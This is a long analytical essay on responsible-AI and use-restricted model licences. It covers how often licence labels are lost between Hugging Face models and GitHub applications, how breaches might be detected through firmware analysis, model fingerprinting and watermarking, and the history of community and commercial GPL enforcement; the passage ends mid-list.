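People who upload a model to Hugging Face can choose a licence label for it. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted 209 repositories with RAIL labels in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then RAIL accounted for 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had a licence, second to Apache 2.0, though it ranked fourth by downloads. RAIL was most common among image generators, because Stable Diffusion had adopted it. Another 3,566 repositories had Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use.

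In 2025 McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. The share had halved, but the number of restricted models had grown to roughly 78,000. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 114,797 AI-specific licence labels in April 2025, or 19.0% of the total. The two teams presumably defined the category differently.

Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had custom licences with use terms. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences. Google has since changed its licensing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the weights of Gemma 2 came with a prohibited-use policy, but a licence list in *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) shows a Gemma 4 model under plain Apache 2.0.

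In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found no licence information for 188,976 of 317,133 language models. Retention rates, the share of later works that keep the original's type of licence, usually exclude such models.

### From one model to the next

A missing licence label is more likely to mean a breach when someone publishes a modified copy of a model than when someone writes a program that uses the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of such copies. It covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models and uses the links that uploaders record between a model and the one it came from. Among the 320,065 parent-child pairs whose licences were compared, the child had a different licence in 14.98%, or about 48,000.

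Laufer and colleagues then checked in which direction models more often moved between each pair of common licences, and looked for the single ordering of licences that fitted the most changes. The best ordering fitted 84% of them, beginning with Gemma, two versions of the Llama licence and two RAIL licences, with Apache 2.0 and the GPL later. Models that left the Gemma licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms required distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues concluded that pressure towards openness outweighed the fear of legal enforcement.

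The ordering shows the direction of licence changes but not how common they are for any one licence. Some of that direction follows from where the licences originate. Model families under the Gemma or Llama licence start with Google or Meta, and someone who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model has no reason to adopt Google's terms, so nearly any change involving the Gemma licence will be a move away from it.

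The 14.98% covers every kind of licence, and most labelled models are permissively licensed, so the rate at which people drop use restrictions could be much higher. The data also exclude modified models uploaded without a record of their parent, which is how someone who wanted to hide a model's origin would upload it.

Ajibode and colleagues also studied longer chains of derived models, such as a model that one person fine-tuned and another then compressed. They judged 34.8% of the licence patterns in these chains incompatible. The most common problem, at 44.7%, was a non-commercial licence followed by a commercial one, while a move from an AI licence with restrictions to an ordinary licence made up 19.3%. They also trained a program to guess missing licences, and including its guesses raised the incompatible share slightly, to 36.8%. The program guessed correctly for about 74% of the models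 they tested it on.

### From models to applications

Jewitt and colleagues, a group at Queen's University in Canada, followed models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, they worked in four steps:

1. They chose 9,112 popular models, each with more than 20 "likes".
2. They searched GitHub for files in the programming language Python that contained the models' names.
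3. They analysed the code to check that it really loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment.
4. They scanned each project's licence files and sorted the licences into categories such as permissive, copyleft and AI-specific.

This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. When a model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% of the application licences were also AI-specific. For models with permissive licences, the matching figure was 91.9%.

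Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications as licence violations. In 84.9% of those violations, the model had an AI licence and the application had a permissive one. When they applied the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which was not designed for AI licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. The violation rate therefore depends heavily on which rules are used to judge compatibility.

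*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, covered a longer route, from a training dataset to a model to an application. It traced 232,270 such chains, involving 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no usable licence label, so the researchers calculated retention from the other 87,639.

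Permissive licences survived from dataset through model to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with heavier obligations survived in less than 7%. AI-specific licences did fairly well at the first step, where 55.8% passed from dataset to model. Only 4.2% then passed from model to application, and 77.9% were replaced by a permissive licence. For example, of the 321 applications that had a licence label and used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence.

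### Why one study found 0.4% and the other 4.2%

The higher figure in the later study does not mean that developers improved. The two samples differ in ways that could explain the gap.

*Don't Trust the Label* includes only models whose publishers declared their training data, which is 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. Publishers who document their data may also explain their licences better, although Jewitt and colleagues say the bias could run in either direction. The sample of applications may also be unrepresentative. In related work, the group excluded GitHub projects that no other user had starred, to remove toy projects. If it did the same here, as the much smaller number of applications suggests, it removed many hobbyists who may never have thought about licences.

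The studies also count differently. The earlier one counts an application that uses a model as one link, while the later one counts it once for each of the model's training datasets. The popular text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 datasets, and 1,656 applications use it, so it alone could supply almost 35,000 of the later study's 232,270 chains. A few applications that kept an AI licence could therefore raise the retention rate a good deal if their models listed many datasets.

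The StarCoder example avoids this problem because it counts applications. Seven of 321 (2.2%) kept the label. All three figures imply that well over 90% of applications do not show the licence category of the restricted model they use.

None of these studies covers closed commercial products such as C's cameras. A company with lawyers might keep better records than the average GitHub project, but device makers' history with copyleft gives little reason to assume so.

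### Labels without licence texts

A work can also keep its licence label without the terms the label refers to. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD included the licence text and a copyright notice, as those licences require. The audit covered 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had such a label.

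| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both the text and the notice.

The difference between models and applications probably comes from the websites that host them. GitHub shows a project as a list of files, which by custom includes one called LICENSE. Hugging Face asks for the licence as an entry in the model's description, and most uploaders don't add a separate licence file. Someone who reads "MIT" on a model's page can easily find the standard text elsewhere, so the missing file may do little practical harm, whatever its legal effect. A custom list of forbidden uses is harder to find from a label, particularly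 if the label just reads "other".

The audit did not cover AI-specific licences, so the 4.2% can't be applied to them. It does show that a retention rate based on labels can overstate how often licence terms survive, because a fine-tuned model may have the right label on its page but contain no copy of the restrictions.

For the few models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice, Jewitt and colleagues also looked for the same notice in applications that used them. They found it in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. However, the developers of those applications had usually included a licence for their own code.

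### Copyleft in the same data

Copyleft shows nearly the opposite pattern to AI licences. *Don't Trust the Label* found that only 0.9% of copyleft labels passed from dataset to model, but 39.0% passed from model to application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* reported 25.3% for model to application.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that copyleft does better among applications because it began in software and is supported by tools developed over decades, including scanners that warn about GPL code.

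Part of the difference, however, is coincidence. Many programmers choose the GPL for reasons unrelated to the model, and almost none choose a RAIL licence for an application. Some copyleft models will therefore end up in copyleft applications even if the developer never looked at the model's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* has the numbers for a rough check. If developers ignored the model's licence, the retention rate for each category should be close to that category's share of all application licences.

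| Model's licence | Retention in applications | Share of all application licences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Permissive licences survive only slightly more often than chance would predict. Their high survival rate does not show that developers respect them, because most applications would be permissive anyway. Copyleft licences are retained at about four times the chance rate, and AI-specific licences at about twice the chance rate. This adjustment leaves copyleft with a much smaller advantage than the unadjusted rates of 25.3% and 0.4% suggest. Non-commercial licences, which also restrict use, do better than copyleft, at about seven times the chance rate.

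The explanation based on tools has another weakness. Jewitt and colleagues report that existing scanners cannot follow a model from Hugging Face into a GitHub application, and that the usual warning about copyleft components never appears for models. A scanner that did not detect a model could hardly have prompted developers to keep its copyleft label. The 5.75% result also weakens this explanation, because software tools have handled MIT and Apache notices for just as long, and developers still left them out.

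Familiarity is a more likely reason. A programmer who sees "GPL" on a model's page probably knows that it may affect their own program's licence, but may not know what "OpenRAIL" requires. In some cases, the same person may also have written both the copyleft model and the application. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without licence scanners, or exclude models and applications by the same author.

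The low figure for copyleft at the first step, from dataset to model, may reflect a legal opinion more than neglect. Many developers do not accept that a model is a derivative of its training data, so they do not think a GPL dataset restricts how they license the model. A team that publishes both a dataset and a model may also put the same AI licence on each, which would raise the 55.8% figure.

### Lost labels, breached clauses and forbidden uses

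The main objection to these figures is that a missing label may be lawful. An application usually contains a line of code with the model's name. When somebody runs the application, a software library uses that name to download the weights from Hugging Face and load them into memory. The developer has published a program that refers to the model but has not distributed the model. Jewitt and colleagues found the applications they studied by searching for this kind of code.

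BigScience's flow-down clause binds distributors, so a developer whose program only names the model can argue that the clause never applied because they did not distribute the model. Jewitt and colleagues assume in *Don't Trust the Label* that integrating a model creates a derivative work, but a court might disagree when the program contains no part of the model.

Researchers who release code without weights sometimes point out that the models they used have their own licence terms. The release accompanying *The Truth Was Never Gone* contains code and results from experiments on several models, including Llama and Gemma. Its licence notes, which a scan of licence labels would miss, state that anyone who distributes a derived model must follow the original model's terms.

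Some applications trigger the clause because their developers copy the weights into the project, ship them inside a product, as C did, or offer the model as a hosted service, which BigScience also counts as distribution. A search for code that loads the model cannot distinguish these developers from those who only name it.

Even when somebody does distribute a model, its licence label is a poor guide to whether they complied. BigScience lets distributors choose another licence as long as it includes the restrictions. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models are subject both to the MIT licence and to the terms of the models they were built from, which one label cannot show. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta asks for a copy of the agreement, a prominent "Built with Llama", a name that starts with "Llama" and an attribution notice in a separate file. A publisher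 could do all or none of this whichever label it picks.

The third possibility, a forbidden use, is independent of the other two. D could track people with a model it received with the licence intact, and an application that dropped StarCoder's label might only complete lines of code.

| | What happened | What would prove it | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost label | The later work has a different type of licence | The two labels | Very common between models and applications |
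| Breached flow-down clause | Someone distributed the model without passing on the restrictions | The distributed files and the terms supplied with them | No reliable rate |
| Forbidden use | Someone used the model for a banned purpose | Evidence of what the user did | Not measured |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a check on the second row in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They linked 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 models and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains. They defined conflict broadly, counting many missing licences and some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, because these differ on patents and attribution. They then reported 60 conflicts to the developers concerned. When they wrote, 11 had been confirmed and eight of those had been fixed. Six of the 11 involved AI-specific licences.

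Developers may have ignored the other 49 reports, so those reports were not necessarily wrong. But 11 confirmations are far too few to show that half of all projects break a licence. They do show that some developers will correct a licence problem when a stranger points it out, without any threat of a lawsuit.

### What later users can learn from the labels

The figures are more useful as evidence about notice, meaning whether later users had a fair chance to learn of the restrictions. Whether the person who left out the restrictions was entitled to do so makes no difference to notice. Notice matters most to a developer that has to rely on contract.

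How much a missing label matters depends on how the user gets the model. A programmer who runs a GitHub project that downloads StarCoder receives the weights from the original source, and can read the licence on StarCoder's page. For the 314 applications, the prohibitions are still recorded on Hugging Face, although a user has to look beyond the application's own licence to find them. Jewitt and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they write that no record of the prohibitions survives.

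A customer who uses the finished application through a website is less likely to find the terms, because the company's computers download the model and the customer may never learn its name. C is even worse off, because B's page showed the wrong licence. Only the studies here that compare models with other models apply directly to C's situation, and they do not report how often use restrictions are retained.

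Users who do see an AI licence often find it hard to understand. Wang and colleagues read samples of licence discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Questions about what a licence allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions about models, compared with 3.6% for software. Half of the model discussions were still open at the time of the study, compared with 12% for software. A user who asks whether a planned use is permitted may therefore never get an answer from the person who chose the licence.

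A developer can give better notice by controlling the download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of open models whose weights are under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable-use policy through a gate that records their agreement. A count based on labels would class Apertus as unrestricted, even though its developers have a better record of who saw the policy than a RAIL label could provide. Jewitt and colleagues also recommend gates or contracts to anyone who needs downstream users to comply.

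But a gate, like the click-to-accept pages of Meta and Stability AI, records nothing about people such as C, who get the model from someone else's copy.

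## How breaches are discovered

A developer can't act on a missing licence or a forbidden use until somebody notices it. Premise 3 is that people outside a company can find out that it is in breach. This is largely true of copyleft, because when a company breaks the GPL, the software it gives its customers contains the evidence. To detect a breach of a use restriction, an outsider has to find out both which model a product contains and what people do with it. Researchers can often identify the model, but they have no comparable way to identify the use.

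### Proving a GPL violation

An investigation usually starts when a customer complains. Harald Welte, who won the Sitecom and D-Link cases, set out what his enforcement project, gpl-violations.org, did next in the slides *Free/Open Source Software License Compliance* (Welte, 2010). Combined with the methods other investigators describe, the work goes like this:

1. Buy the product, which proves that the company distributed the software, and record what came with it.
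2. Look for the licence text and for either the source code or a written offer of it.
3. Get a copy of the device's firmware and unpack it.
4. Search the unpacked files for traces of known GPL programs.
5. Ask the company for the source, try to build it, and compare the result with the firmware.

Once Welte had confirmed a violation, he sent the company a warning with a tight deadline. If it did not sign a promise to stop, he hired a technical expert to write a study and applied for a preliminary injunction.

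Many amateurs go wrong when checking whether a company has offered the source code. According to *FOSS compliance engineering in the embedded industry* (Coughlan and Hemel, 2009), one of the most common mistaken reports to gpl-violations.org was that a company had put firmware on its website without the source. The company may instead have put a written offer of the source in the manual, on a leaflet in the box or in the device's menus.

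Step 3 is easier than it sounds. A firmware file consists of several parts laid end to end, typically the Linux kernel and one or more compressed file systems. Runs of zeros often separate the parts, and most compressed parts begin with a recognisable sequence of bytes. Coughlan and Hemel took apart a router's firmware with ordinary Linux tools and found text from the kernel inside. They write that unpacking often takes a few minutes, but checking that the source matches the firmware takes much longer.

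Compiling a program turns its instructions into machine code but leaves its error messages and other text intact, so copied code can be identified by searching for that text. *Finding Software License Violations Through Binary Code Clone Detection* (Hemel, Kalleberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that automates the search with a database of 42 million pieces of text from open-source programs. For each match, the tool gives an open-source program points equal to the length of the text divided by 5^(n−1), where n is the number of programs that contain it. A 40-character message adds 40 points if it appears in only one program, but only 1.6 if it appears in three. OSADL reports that dozens, hundreds or even thousands of pieces of text often match, which makes it "virtually impossible to deny reuse", and that the matches can even reveal the exact version.

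A match doesn't prove a violation, since the company may have enclosed a written offer or bought a separate licence. Step 5 exposes incomplete source. In one review, Software Freedom Conservancy told a company that its source code produced version "1800" of several libraries, while the device contained version "2400".

### Locked devices and private servers

Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware, which makes it unreadable without a key stored in the device. An investigator may then have to open the case and connect a computer to the serial port, a maintenance connection that is sometimes just a row of unlabelled solder pads. Coughlan and Hemel warn that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and similar laws may forbid some of these methods.

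AI has recently made locked devices easier to open. *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering* (Gingerich, 2026) describes a growing number of reports from people who have got into their own devices, nearly all with the help of a language model. Owners of one Zyxel network switch used to have to modify the hardware to install other software. Developers then used AI to work out the file format that the factory software expects, and owners can now replace that software in a couple of minutes. These people wanted to change their devices, not prove a violation, but an investigator at step 3 needs the same skill.

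These methods don't work for software that a company runs only on its own servers, because there is no product to buy and unpack. This matters little for the GPL, which allows private use. It matters more for the AGPL, which also covers software offered over a network. Users see only what the server sends back, and may have to guess from its web pages or error messages which program is running.

What outsiders can't see is therefore mostly conduct that the GPL allows. A ban on surveillance applies to exactly this kind of private conduct.

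### Identifying the model in a product

A watermark or a fingerprint can link a product to a model. A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer adds, while a fingerprint is a characteristic the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that watermarking a model cannot protect versions that are already public, whereas a developer can take a fingerprint at any time.

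Identification is most reliable when the investigator has the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama, some trained from scratch and others fine-tuned from those. All but one of the statistical tests reliably separated related from unrelated models. The exception was a crude measure of similarity, on which a coding model descended from Llama 2 scored as less similar to Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

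An investigator who can only send questions to a product has a harder task. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model came from another model. The researchers gave both models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and counted how often they produced the same next token, a word or part of a word. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measured how often the suspect agreed with each of a set of unrelated control models. They concluded that the suspect came from the other model only if those two agreed significantly more often than the suspect agreed with any control.

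Researchers used more than 600 public models to test a method of detecting whether one model was derived from another. Between 90% and 95% of the models the method flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship, and two models trained on similar data can look related when they are not.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by looking for shared mistakes, much as a teacher who suspects copying compares wrong answers. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model usually doesn't. It puts each question to the suspect model four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the original's mistakes. With the false-positive rate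 held to 1%, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs among 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones. Four earlier methods detected between 7% and 19%.

Much of that gap comes from the test conditions. The original models often received plain text while the suspect models received prompts in a chat format, which made the earlier methods less accurate. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method detected 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma detected 89.8%. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported high detection rates and almost no false positives for its own method, but that method detected only 7.1% of related pairs in Stemma's main test. An error rate measured on one set of models may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on another.

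Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for searching the whole market. Suppose developer A tests 1,000 products, ten of which contain its model. At Stemma's rates, A would correctly flag about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged products would be false positives. The test is more useful for checking a product that A already has reason to suspect. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the test as the only basis for enforcement.

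They also assumed, like Nikolić and colleagues, that nobody was trying to defeat the test. A company that controls the product can filter out suspicious questions or alter the answers. In experiments, *iSeal* (2025) found that such attacks reduced the success rate of earlier methods to 0%, while its own method stayed at 100%.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes identifying a model by the internal patterns that appear when it refuses a harmful request. These patterns survived fine-tuning and merging but were vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. Someone who wants a model for a forbidden purpose may remove its refusals anyway and could damage the fingerprint without knowing it existed.

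### Distilled models

Most fingerprints do not carry over to a distilled model, which learns from the original model's answers and need not contain any of its weights. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), five earlier fingerprints failed in every distillation test. A new one, which the developer must build into the model beforehand, carried over even when only 5% of the distillation data came from the subject area it was tied to.

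Stemma's results include some models labelled "distilled", which were existing models that somebody had trained further on a stronger model's answers. The test checked for the existing model, not the stronger one, so its 87.8% result does not show that it can identify the stronger model.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a student model was trained on a teacher model's watermarked text. A secret key slightly influences which words the teacher chooses, and a student trained on the text picks up a trace of the pattern. To test a suspect model, the researchers compare its text with text produced under the real key and under many decoy keys, and check whether the real key fits best. They trained 1,200 students on watermarked text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% when the watermark depended on one token of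 context and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

Further training on unmarked text can weaken the watermark's signal. Watermarking also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a hosted model's developer adds the watermark on its own servers. Someone who distils an open-weight model runs it on their own computer and can leave the watermark out.

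Without a watermark, an investigator needs something to compare the student with. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) first measured the probability that a student model assigned to text from each of four possible teachers. This method never identified the real teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. They then measured how much higher that probability was than the one assigned by an earlier version of the same student, and identified the right teacher for all 19 students. But they needed access to the student's probabilities, which a finished product rarely reveals, and they assumed that each student had only one teacher.

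### What people do with the model

Fingerprint tests can identify a model's weights but cannot show how the model is used. If a museum used a camera to count visitors and a police force used the same camera to follow a protester home, every fingerprint test would give the same result for both, since both cameras contain the same weights. Better tests would not change this, because the difference lies in where the camera is pointed and what people do with its reports. The provider of a hosted model may have usage logs, but the developer of an open-weight model receives none.

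Evidence of use therefore has to come from people and documents. Published papers are unusually informative because researchers often name both the model and what they used it for. Papers by Chinese researchers, for example, revealed military work with Meta's Llama. But people who know they are breaking a licence can choose not to publish.

Procurement records can show what a public body bought and why. In early 2020, documents obtained through public-records requests helped reveal how American police were using Clearview AI's face-recognition software. But a contract usually names the seller, not the model inside the product. Police forces can often withhold details of their methods, and private companies generally don't have to answer public-records requests.

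Whistleblowers are the best source on private conduct because an employee may know both which model a company uses and what for. But they risk their jobs by reporting a breach, and they first have to recognise it. An engineer at camera maker C who checked the model's licence would find B's "MIT" label and conclude that the use was allowed.

Victims know they were harmed but often don't know the cause. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and he learned about the software from an officer's remark during questioning. Someone who is watched but never arrested may never find out. Journalists can piece together what victims know, but they tend to look for scandals, and there is usually something more scandalous to report than a breached licence.

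Evidence of a forbidden use is usually scattered among people who don't know one another. The victim can't identify the model and has no contact with the developer who could recognise it.

### The argument for tracking tools

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers urgently need tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions, and called the existing ones "severely lacking". Open-source projects rely on automated scanners, manual code reviews and reports from the community. The researchers proposed better channels for public complaints and thought fingerprints and watermarks might help. They warned that without such tools, people may grow cynical about the licences, and developers may instead train models to fail at forbidden tasks.

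Their evidence comes partly from the 308 licences that people created with their online generator in 14 months. All 308 contain the ten compulsory clauses, so only the fifteen optional ones show what users wanted. The table covers ten of those fifteen:

| Optional clause | Share of licences |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving others, including hiding a system's known dangers | 25% |
| Defaming, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
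| Breaking the law | 23% |
| Spreading personal information that could harm someone | 20% |
| Creating malware | 19% |
| Publishing machine-generated content without saying so | 18% |
| Building military weapons | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or injury (two versions) | 13% and 14% |

McDuff and colleagues suggest that people chose the clauses on war and injury less often because they find it hard to imagine a text generator causing either. But the ten compulsory clauses already include a ban on "weaponry or warfare", so a user worried about weapons had little reason to add another.

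These figures show what developers want to forbid, but not how often anybody breaks the restrictions or whether a tool could detect the breaches. The main argument for tracking tools is the lack of alternatives. A complaints channel would help when somebody has seen a breach, and a fingerprint could then confirm which model was used, but neither would uncover a use that nobody outside the organisation knows about.

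### Which clauses outsiders can check

Nobody has measured how often outsiders detect breaches of each clause. The table therefore ranks typical clauses by who would normally see a breach, from the easiest breaches to observe to the hardest.

| Clause | Who would see a breach | What they would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the developer and pass on the terms | Anyone who opens the model's page or the product's manual | That the product contains the model, if nobody says so |
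| No deepfakes of people without consent, when published | The person shown and everyone who sees the picture | Which model made it |
| No harassment or defamation | The target | Who did it, whether they used AI, and which model |
| No chatbots posing as humans | The person talking to it, if they become suspicious | That no human wrote the messages, and which model did |
| No malware | The victim of the attack | That the attacker used AI, and which model |
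| No automated decisions on someone's legal rights without disclosure and a right of appeal | The person affected sees the decision but not how the organisation made it | That software decided, and which model |
| No private surveillance or profiling | Usually only the user and perhaps the supplier | Nearly everything |
| No weapons work | A few people, often bound by secrecy laws | Nearly everything |

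Breaches that are easy to see can still be hard to trace. Thousands of people may see a deepfake without being able to tell which of many image generators produced it. A watermark could identify the generator if the person who made the image used a version of the model that adds one.

Some of the bans that safety-minded developers care about most are among the hardest for outsiders to check. Two of the hardest to check, the bans on warfare and on using personal data to infer more about someone without consent, are compulsory in the generator, so all 308 licences contain them.

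A developer could make some bans easier to check by applying them to sellers. Usually only insiders can see whether an organisation is tracking people, but a company that sells a tracking product has to tell customers what the product does. If the licence banned selling or advertising products for tracking people, the developer could use the company's brochure as evidence. The clause would not cover an organisation that builds a tracking system for its own use.

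### How A might find C and D

A downstream developer that breaches the restrictions is easiest to catch if it publishes its model. The original developer can then download the weights and compare them with its own, even if the downstream developer did not say where the model came from.

C also leaves evidence. If C sells its cameras to the public, A can buy one, extract the software and look for the weights. A manual that omits A's restrictions would help show that C broke the flow-down clause, and C's advertising would probably show that it designed the camera to follow people. If C has encrypted the weights, A will find it harder to identify them. The query tests above were designed for language models that answer in text. C's camera takes in video and sends out alerts, so A would need a different test and could not assume the same error rates.

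A's bigger problem is knowing to buy this particular camera. GPL investigations usually begin with a dissatisfied customer, but C's customer, police force D, has no reason to complain because it got what it wanted. C believes the model is free to use. A might hear about the camera from a competitor or a former employee, or not at all.

Finding the model in C's camera would not prove that D uses it to follow people through the city, because D could be using the same camera to count traffic. To show that D follows people, A would need something like a contract that describes the purpose, an officer willing to talk, or records disclosed in a criminal trial. If D had instead downloaded B's model and run it on recorded footage in its own offices, A would have no camera to buy and no contract with C to request, and would probably depend on somebody inside the force.

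## Community and commercial enforcement of copyleft

Premise 4 is that someone has both the legal standing and the motive to act on a discovered breach. Copyright holders have standing, and thousands of people hold copyright in Linux alone, but very few have ever enforced it. Some practise community enforcement, which puts compliance ahead of money. Others practise commercial enforcement, which aims to earn money from damages, settlements or paid licences. Community enforcers have lacked the funds to pursue most violations. Commercial enforcement can pay for itself, but the enforcer can profit without any user receiving source code.

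### Private letters and the Linksys router

For about a decade after Stallman wrote the GPL in 1989, the Free Software Foundation was the only organisation visibly enforcing it. *A Practical Guide to GPL Compliance* (Kuhn, Williamson and Sandler, 2008) describes how the foundation contacted violators confidentially and helped them comply. Companies often replied that they hadn't known their product contained GPL code. A private letter suits such companies because they need information more than a threat.

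The Linksys router case of 2003 showed the drawback of patience. Bradley Kuhn, who ran the foundation at the time, recalled weekly conference calls over 30 or 40 weeks in which Harald Welte, a member of the coalition it led, asked why the foundation had not sued. Kuhn later decided that Welte had been right, according to Edge. Welte dates the first source release to two months into the dispute and full compliance to four months, but Kuhn's memory of the calls implies a longer dispute. The release also still lacked the wireless driver. Even four months is a large part of a router's time on the market, and Welte complained that Linksys had lost nothing by waiting.

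The case also produced OpenWrt, router software that is the best result of copyleft enforcement so far. Software Freedom Conservancy credits the project with pushing manufacturers to build better routers, because they now have to compete or cooperate with hobbyists. A cash settlement would not have done this. But the Conservancy also acknowledges that volunteers very rarely build such projects, even when enforcers obtain working source code.

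Welte began suing the German subsidiaries of device makers that would not sign a promise to stop violating the license. By December 2010 he had more than 100 settlements and more than five injunctions that stopped sales until the company complied, although he held copyright in only part of the Linux kernel. Community enforcement in Germany depended heavily on his spare time, and by 2014 he was working on other things and his project was mostly inactive.

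### The 2015 principles and the problem of funding

In October 2015 the Conservancy and the foundation wrote down the customs that community enforcers had followed since 2001, as announced in Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy and FSF Publish Principles of Copyleft Enforcement* (2015). The main rules in Software Freedom Conservancy's *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* are:

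- compliance comes before every other goal;
- a lawsuit is a last resort;
- talks begin in private, though the enforcer may go public, after ample warning, if a company uses the secrecy to stall;
- the enforcer may charge for its time but must not put financial gain first or take money to overlook a violation;
- companies that make an honest mistake and fix it promptly should get their permission back.

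The principles allow financial penalties because companies would otherwise wait for a complaint before complying, which is also the reason Kuhn gave. The principles also say that, without penalties, honest companies would be at a disadvantage because they pay for compliance staff from the start.

The Conservancy has charged little and tries to avoid injunctions. In one case it found a way to keep 80,000 non-compliant devices out of landfill. Kühn and Sandler (2016) reported in *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* that settlements usually failed to cover even the staff costs, and that the Conservancy had received no enforcement income since its 2012 financial year. Donors covered the rest. A summer appeal in 2026 raised about $275,000, partly to employ a full-time litigation lawyer. PPC Land notes that Vizio, the Conservancy's opponent in court,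 now belongs to Walmart.

Many copyright holders have standing but will not use it openly. For years the Conservancy relied on the copyright in BusyBox, a set of system tools, to make companies release their Linux source as well. In May 2012 it formed a coalition of kernel developers who could enforce the Linux copyright directly. Two years later, only two members had identified themselves publicly, and roughly a dozen others had joined anonymously. Some kernel programmers cannot enforce the copyright in their work because their employer owns it.

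### Selling exceptions to copyleft

Artifex offers Ghostscript under both copyleft and a paid licence, a practice called dual licensing or selling exceptions. Any company that owns all the copyright in a program can do the same, as the owner of the MySQL database does. A company that does so has a strong motive to find violators, since each one is a potential customer.

The owner also gains by making copyleft look as demanding as possible. Kuhn accused Oracle, which owns MySQL, of telling companies that a program falls under the GPL merely because it sends queries to a MySQL server. He called this a "corrupt use of copyleft" because Oracle wanted to sell licences rather than obtain source code. The Conservancy also reads the GPL broadly. Its lawyers think that almost any module loaded into the Linux kernel must be released under the GPL, though many corporate lawyers disagree. Unlike Oracle,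 the Conservancy seeks the module's source code in these disputes rather than payment.

Some free-software advocates accept the sale of exceptions to copyleft licences. Stallman has defended it, arguing that permissive licences also let companies put code into closed products and that the income can pay programmers to keep improving the free version. A company that buys an exception becomes a lawful user, even though its customers get no source code.

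An AI developer could sell exceptions to a ban on commercial use in the same way, but selling exceptions to a ban on surveillance would permit the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

### Patrick McHardy's claims

Patrick McHardy once led the team that maintains netfilter, the part of Linux on which Welte had based his lawsuits. He wrote only a fraction of one per cent of the kernel, but no other individual programmer is known to have made as much money from enforcing the GPL. Like Welte, he used signed promises to stop violating the licence, but for a different purpose.

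German courts presume that someone who has infringed a copyright will do so again, unless the infringer signs a promise backed by a penalty. If a company breaks a court order instead, it pays its fine to the state. If it breaks a signed promise, it pays the copyright owner. Marcus v. Welser, in *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, describes how an enforcer can exploit this in three stages:

1. The enforcer finds a clear breach, such as missing source code, and sends a warning letter. The company fixes the fault and signs a promise to pay a penalty for any future breach, in an amount the enforcer will set and a court can review.
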